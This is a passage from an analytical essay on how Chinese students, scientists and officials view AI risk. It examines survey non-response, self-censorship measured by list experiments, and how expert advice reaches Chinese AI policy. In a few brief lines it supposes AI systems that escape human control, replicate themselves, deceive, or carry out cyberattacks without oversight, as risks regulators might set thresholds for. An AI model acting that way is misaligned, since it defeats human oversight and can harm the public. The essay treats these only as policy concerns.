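Finally, officials may worry more than they admit and be preparing quietly. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told AFP that concerns about AI safety in the two countries have more in common than people think, but that in China they don't become public controversies. He thought AI agents that carry out cyberattacks without human oversight would rank very high among the government's worries. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) combines this idea with Tse's,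 since it describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. The two ideas are compatible because officials who think they can control AI's risks have reason to prepare for them.

Xi's call for an emergency response system and some research close to the party are signs of preparation. Weng Chunlu, in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), warned of an AI "Chernobyl" and argued that planners should set safety thresholds, design for the worst case and build in backups. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials. A single academic article doesn't show what the leadership has decided, but it does show that a student there could publish on the risk of an AI disaster without treating it as a foreign fantasy.

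So far, however, the preparations officials have announced are mostly institutions they want to create, and the rules that set specific numbers concern what users type. Evidence that fear of losing control has begun to shape policy would be much stronger if Chinese regulators set a level of self-replication or deception at which a company must stop training a model, or if the two governments agreed that an escaped AI system counts as a serious incident even when it has done no damage.

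## Whether the samples stand for policymakers and influential scientists

One reader on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, was surprised by how little the students in the 2024 survey seemed to worry. Social media posts and articles about safety institutes had given the reader the impression that Chinese academics were more concerned about AI than Americans were. The reader asked how well the results represented policymakers and influential scientists.

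Corvino replied that the Communist Party's views need not correlate strongly with those of Chinese citizens. He wrote that the two could be unrelated or even opposed, as when the government trades personal freedoms for national security. He also thought that Xi and the government were starting to take AI risks more seriously, though he called the picture mostly unclear.

Corvino's reply is reasonable but doesn't quite answer the question. Correlation measures whether two groups' views move together, while a representative sample has to match the level of concern in the group it represents. If officials' concern rose and fell with students' but was always 30 points higher, the correlation would be perfect, but the student survey would still badly underestimate officials' concern. The reply also covers the party but not the scientists.

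The views of citizens and the party sometimes move together. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that worry about losing jobs to AI has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy specialists and apparently senior officials. The party is also increasingly worried about this public anxiety. Surveillance is closer to Corvino's description, since the students ranked it as their top concern about AI and the government is the main user of surveillance.

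### From students to the people in charge

Graduates of Tsinghua and Peking University have a better chance than most of reaching high office, but it takes decades. Of the 205 full members of the party's Central Committee, 167 were born in the 1960s, according to Reddy and Bhole (2022) of the Organisation for Research on China and Asia. Those members were between 52 and 62 when their term began in October 2022, which is fairly young for the committee. Caixin Global's *A Younger Generation Is Now the Majority in Communist Party's Elite Body* (2022) reports that people born after 1960 dominated it for the first time. The average age of the new Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, was 65.1, according to Asia Society's *The Rise of Xi Jinping's Young Guards*.

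A student who was 20 when surveyed will reach the age of those 167 members between about 2056 and 2066. By then, the student will have had more than 30 years to change their mind about AI, with far better evidence than anyone had in April 2024.

Most of the students will never hold such a post, and most people who do hold one studied elsewhere. In *The Makeup of the CCP Elite (Updated)*, Shih and Yang count 1,021 members of the party elite, including provincial leaders, under the previous Central Committee. Nineteen had a first degree from Tsinghua and 37 from Peking University, together 5.5 percent of the group. The Central Party School had awarded master's degrees to 132 of them, more than Tsinghua, Peking and Renmin universities combined.

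If one in 500 students at the two universities eventually joined this elite (an invented rate), the survey's 1,028 respondents would include about two future leaders. Nobody could tell from the totals whether those two were among the 17 percent who worried about a threat to the human race. The party may also favour people with particular views on technology or risk when it chooses whom to promote.

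The students are a better guide to the next generation of AI researchers and company founders. Graduates of the Yao Class, a highly selective programme that Andrew Yao created at Tsinghua, have founded leading AI companies, and a talented graduate can run a research team or a start-up long before being considered for the Central Committee. But the survey covered students in all subjects, and Corvino and Li don't report separate results for those who study AI.

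### The people who did not answer

The only survey figure for influential scientists comes from Zeng and Sun's survey, in which 72 percent of respondents with academic honours said that strong AI poses an existential risk. Non-response could distort that figure by much more than the 11-point margin of sampling error.

Suppose researchers invite 300 scientists with national honours to take a survey, and 60 of them (20 percent) answer. Both numbers are invented. If 72 percent of those who answer see an existential risk, that is about 43 people, and the views of the other 240 are unknown. The true share among all 300 could be anywhere from 14 percent (43 people), if none of the 240 sees an existential risk, to 94 percent (283 people), if all of them do.

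If *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of respondents who see a risk, the true share among everyone invited lies between *r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these bounds is 1 − *r*, which depends only on the response rate, so inviting 3,000 scientists instead of 300 would not narrow it.

| Response rate (%) | Lowest possible share (%) | Highest possible share (%) |
|---|---|---|
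| 20 | 14 | 94 |
| 50 | 36 | 86 |
| 80 | 58 | 78 |
| 95 | 68 | 73 |

Of the scientists who responded, 72 percent saw a risk. We can be sure that most of the invited scientists agreed only if at least 70 percent of them responded (0.5 divided by 0.72). The international surveys of AI researchers had much lower response rates. Only 15 percent of the researchers invited by Grace and colleagues responded, and about half of those put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5 percent or more. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the share of all invited researchers with that view could be anywhere from about 8 to 93 percent.

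The extremes of these bounds are very unlikely, so it is more useful to ask how much nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn the result. In the example with 300 scientists, fewer than half of the whole group would see an existential risk only if fewer than about 45 percent of the nonrespondents did. That is 27 points below the share among respondents.

A gap that large is plausible for the 2021 survey, which probably attracted people who already took strong AI seriously. It is less plausible for the survey by Grace and colleagues, who took steps to avoid this. The students' small payments probably helped too, by attracting some people who had no interest in AI.

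The researchers could narrow the range with fairly little work by randomly picking 30 of the 240 scientists who did not respond and phoning them until all 30 had answered one question. If 15 of the 30 saw an existential risk, the estimate for the whole group would be 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 50, or about 54 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points. That would still be imprecise, but the range would be 28 points wide instead of 80.

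### What respondents kept to themselves

Some respondents may not say what they think. Corvino and Li kept the answers anonymous, but the students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid, and some might have worried that their answers could be traced to them. The students strongly supported government regulation and cooperation with the United States, both of which the government also favors. Corvino and Li acknowledge that this problem was hard to control for.

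Political scientists often measure self-censorship with a list experiment. They randomly split respondents into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and each person says only how many they agree with. The second group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 70 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, because the groups are otherwise alike. The researchers never learn which individuals agreed with it.

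The protection fails for anyone who agrees with all four statements or with none, so researchers choose harmless statements to make it unlikely that someone would accept them all or reject them all. They then ask the sensitive question directly and compare the two results.

A list experiment needs a large sample. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their counts, a made-up but reasonable figure, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.81/500 + 0.81/500, or about 0.057. That gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 points if all 1,000 people were asked directly. A list experiment among Corvino and Li's students could therefore have detected only a large amount of self-censorship.

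Direct questions can overstate political support in China by a large amount. In June 2020, political scientists surveyed about 2,000 people online. Asked directly, 94 percent supported Xi's leadership, but the list experiment put his support between 65 and 70 percent. Support for the view that China's system of government is best was 86 percent when people were asked directly and just over 50 percent in the list experiment. A second survey that November gave similar results. On average, direct questions overstated support by between 25 and 29 points.

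*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found a smaller gap of 16 to 22 points in an online survey with four list experiments. The gap was widest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Students in Beijing are young and urban, so they could be more prone to self-censorship than most people. But *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when researchers told them the party was connected to the survey.

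The effect is probably smaller on a question about AI and extinction. People can only give the approved answer if they know what it is, and in April 2024 the government was promoting AI while also calling for it to stay under human control. Another list experiment, in Beijing, found that people were more candid about economic issues than about fundamental political ones. The risk of extinction from AI has even less to do with the party's legitimacy than economic issues do.

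In a worst case, dishonest answers from the students would have shifted every result 29 points toward the government's preference. Correcting for that would lower support for regulation from 85 to 56 percent, and the share expecting more good than harm from 80 to 51 percent. Both would still be majorities. But the share who thought safe AI requires cooperation with the United States would fall from 61 to 32 percent, so that result needs more caution than the other two.

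If the approved answer was that they were not worried, the same correction would raise the share of students worried about the human race from 17 to 46 percent, which is also the share of Americans who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned. Self-censorship could therefore explain the whole gap between the two countries on that question, but only if students found it as risky to admit fear of AI as to criticise Xi, which is hard to believe.

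The students' answers to the regulation question also give little sign of fear. Students who were uncomfortable with the question might have chosen "neutral or uncertain", but only 8.65 percent chose it, the lowest share for any of the seven single-answer questions. On the question about the threat to the human race, 19 percent did. This is weak evidence, because a frightened student could instead have agreed that the government should regulate AI.

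On LessWrong, Corvino wrote that every Chinese student he and Li talked to about the survey seemed relaxed about filling it in, and mostly amused, because personal surveys are so uncommon in China. He called this impression "just vibes", which is fair, since students who were worried about the survey had good reason not to discuss it with the people running it. He also said he and Li ran the survey themselves and nobody gave them any trouble.

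In the Beijing list experiment, government employees and probationary party members were among the groups most inclined to censor themselves. Even if someone got permission to survey Chinese officials about AI, the officials might therefore answer direct questions less honestly than the students did.

Private conversations between governments may show policymakers' views better than surveys do. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that when officials tell their foreign counterparts that they take a risk very seriously, a longer discussion often reveals whether they have given it much thought. But the public rarely learns what happened in these meetings, and the available accounts usually come from one side.

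### How experts' ideas reach policy

An accurate average of Chinese researchers' views would still be a poor guide to policy, because some researchers have far more influence than others. In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

1. Something changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, and creates a problem.
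2. Xi's priorities and party ideology shape how people understand the problem and which solutions are off limits.
3. Scholars, AI scientists, journalists and companies argue about what to do. Sheehan calls this the "world of ideas".
4. Ministries and party bodies turn some of the proposals into rules.

Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found that, as of 2023, most of the work on AI rules took place in the last two layers, and Xi set general goals without managing the details. He also found the debate on AI unusually open for China, perhaps because the questions were new and technical and the ministries didn't yet have entrenched interests to defend.

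*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows that the public can sometimes influence the outcome too. In 2020, a magazine article that drew on work by Chinese labour sociologists caused a public outcry by describing how delivery apps' algorithms exploited and endangered couriers. Regulators were already writing rules on recommendation algorithms because the party wanted control over which news people saw, and within a year of the outcry they had added protections for such workers to the draft.

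China has had no comparable outcry about human extinction, and concern about it has reached officials mainly through scientists. According to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), senior academics often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, because they fill the government's advisory bodies and company executives are less able to shape the debate.

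In September 2021, Xue Lan's advisory committee called for AI to remain under human control. Sheehan points out that this was only soft law from one ministry, but that nearly the same words appeared two years later in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

The similar wording is good evidence that the leadership got an idea from its advisers, though officials could also have taken it from the international debate. It is weaker evidence that the leadership shares the scientists' fears. Chinese leaders had been saying for years that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, so scientists and censors can endorse the same sentence about AI safety and mean different things by it.

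The party's leaders went further in July 2024, when a major policy document called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appears in a section on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and separately from the party's plans for online content. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But an official explanation of the document mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, and did not explicitly mention extreme risks.

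A survey would count an influential adviser such as Gao Wen as just one respondent among hundreds. Gao is a dean at Peking University and directs a major AI laboratory. As of August 2024, he was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In a 2021 paper, apparently the same one that Huang worked on, he and his co-authors warned that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures.

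Gao's example also shows that an influential scientist who has written about catastrophe may not urge the government to act quickly. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Yao and Zhou Bowen argued there that research urgently needed to shift towards safety, so officials who listened to all three could have chosen the advice they preferred.

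Experts influence policy most directly when they write the policy documents themselves. In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's contributors came from research laboratories, universities, technical organisations close to the government, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

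The new version covers nearly 30 risks, including loss of human control and the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

The framework isn't binding, but it may soon affect binding rules. Within four months of the first version, the standards body TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

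Sheehan and Singer still think that the main purpose of China's binding rules will remain control of political content, and that the government gives more weight to development than to risk in both what it says and what it does. The labelling standards fit that view because they deal with online content, which the party has always cared about, and companies can comply without slowing their research.

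The views of a few advisers can differ greatly from the average. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, 100 of whom consider loss of control an urgent problem, and a committee of ten researchers drawn from the 1,000 drafts the national safety standard. A perfect survey would find that 10 percent of researchers were worried. But if seven of the worried researchers sat on the committee, it would have a 70 percent majority for strict rules. If none did, the standard might not mention loss of control at all.

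The officials who appoint such a committee know roughly what its members think. They may choose worried scientists because they are already worried themselves, or because they want someone credible to send to international meetings. A text that warns of losing control of AI is therefore evidence about both the officials who approved it and the scientists who wrote it, and the two are hard to separate.

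### What each kind of evidence can show

In the table below, "fair" means the evidence comes from members of the group and gives a rough idea of what they think or of the position they have taken. "Weak" means the evidence is indirect or comes from a small or unusual part of the group. No evidence rates better than fair for any group.

| Evidence | General public | Elite students | AI researchers in China | Influential scientists | Officials |
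|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International public polls | Fair on benefits, none on extinction | Weak | None | None | None |
| 2024 student survey | Weak | Fair | Weak | None | None |
| Chinese surveys of 2021 and 2023 | Weak | None | Fair, but old | Weak, with 63 people | None |
| International surveys of AI researchers | None | None | Weak, with no separate results on extinction for China | None | None |
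| Scientists' speeches and joint statements | None | None | Weak | Fair on what some believe, weak on how many | Weak |
| Frameworks and standards that experts help write | None | None | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Laws, plans and leaders' speeches | None | None | None | None | Fair on official positions, weak on private views |
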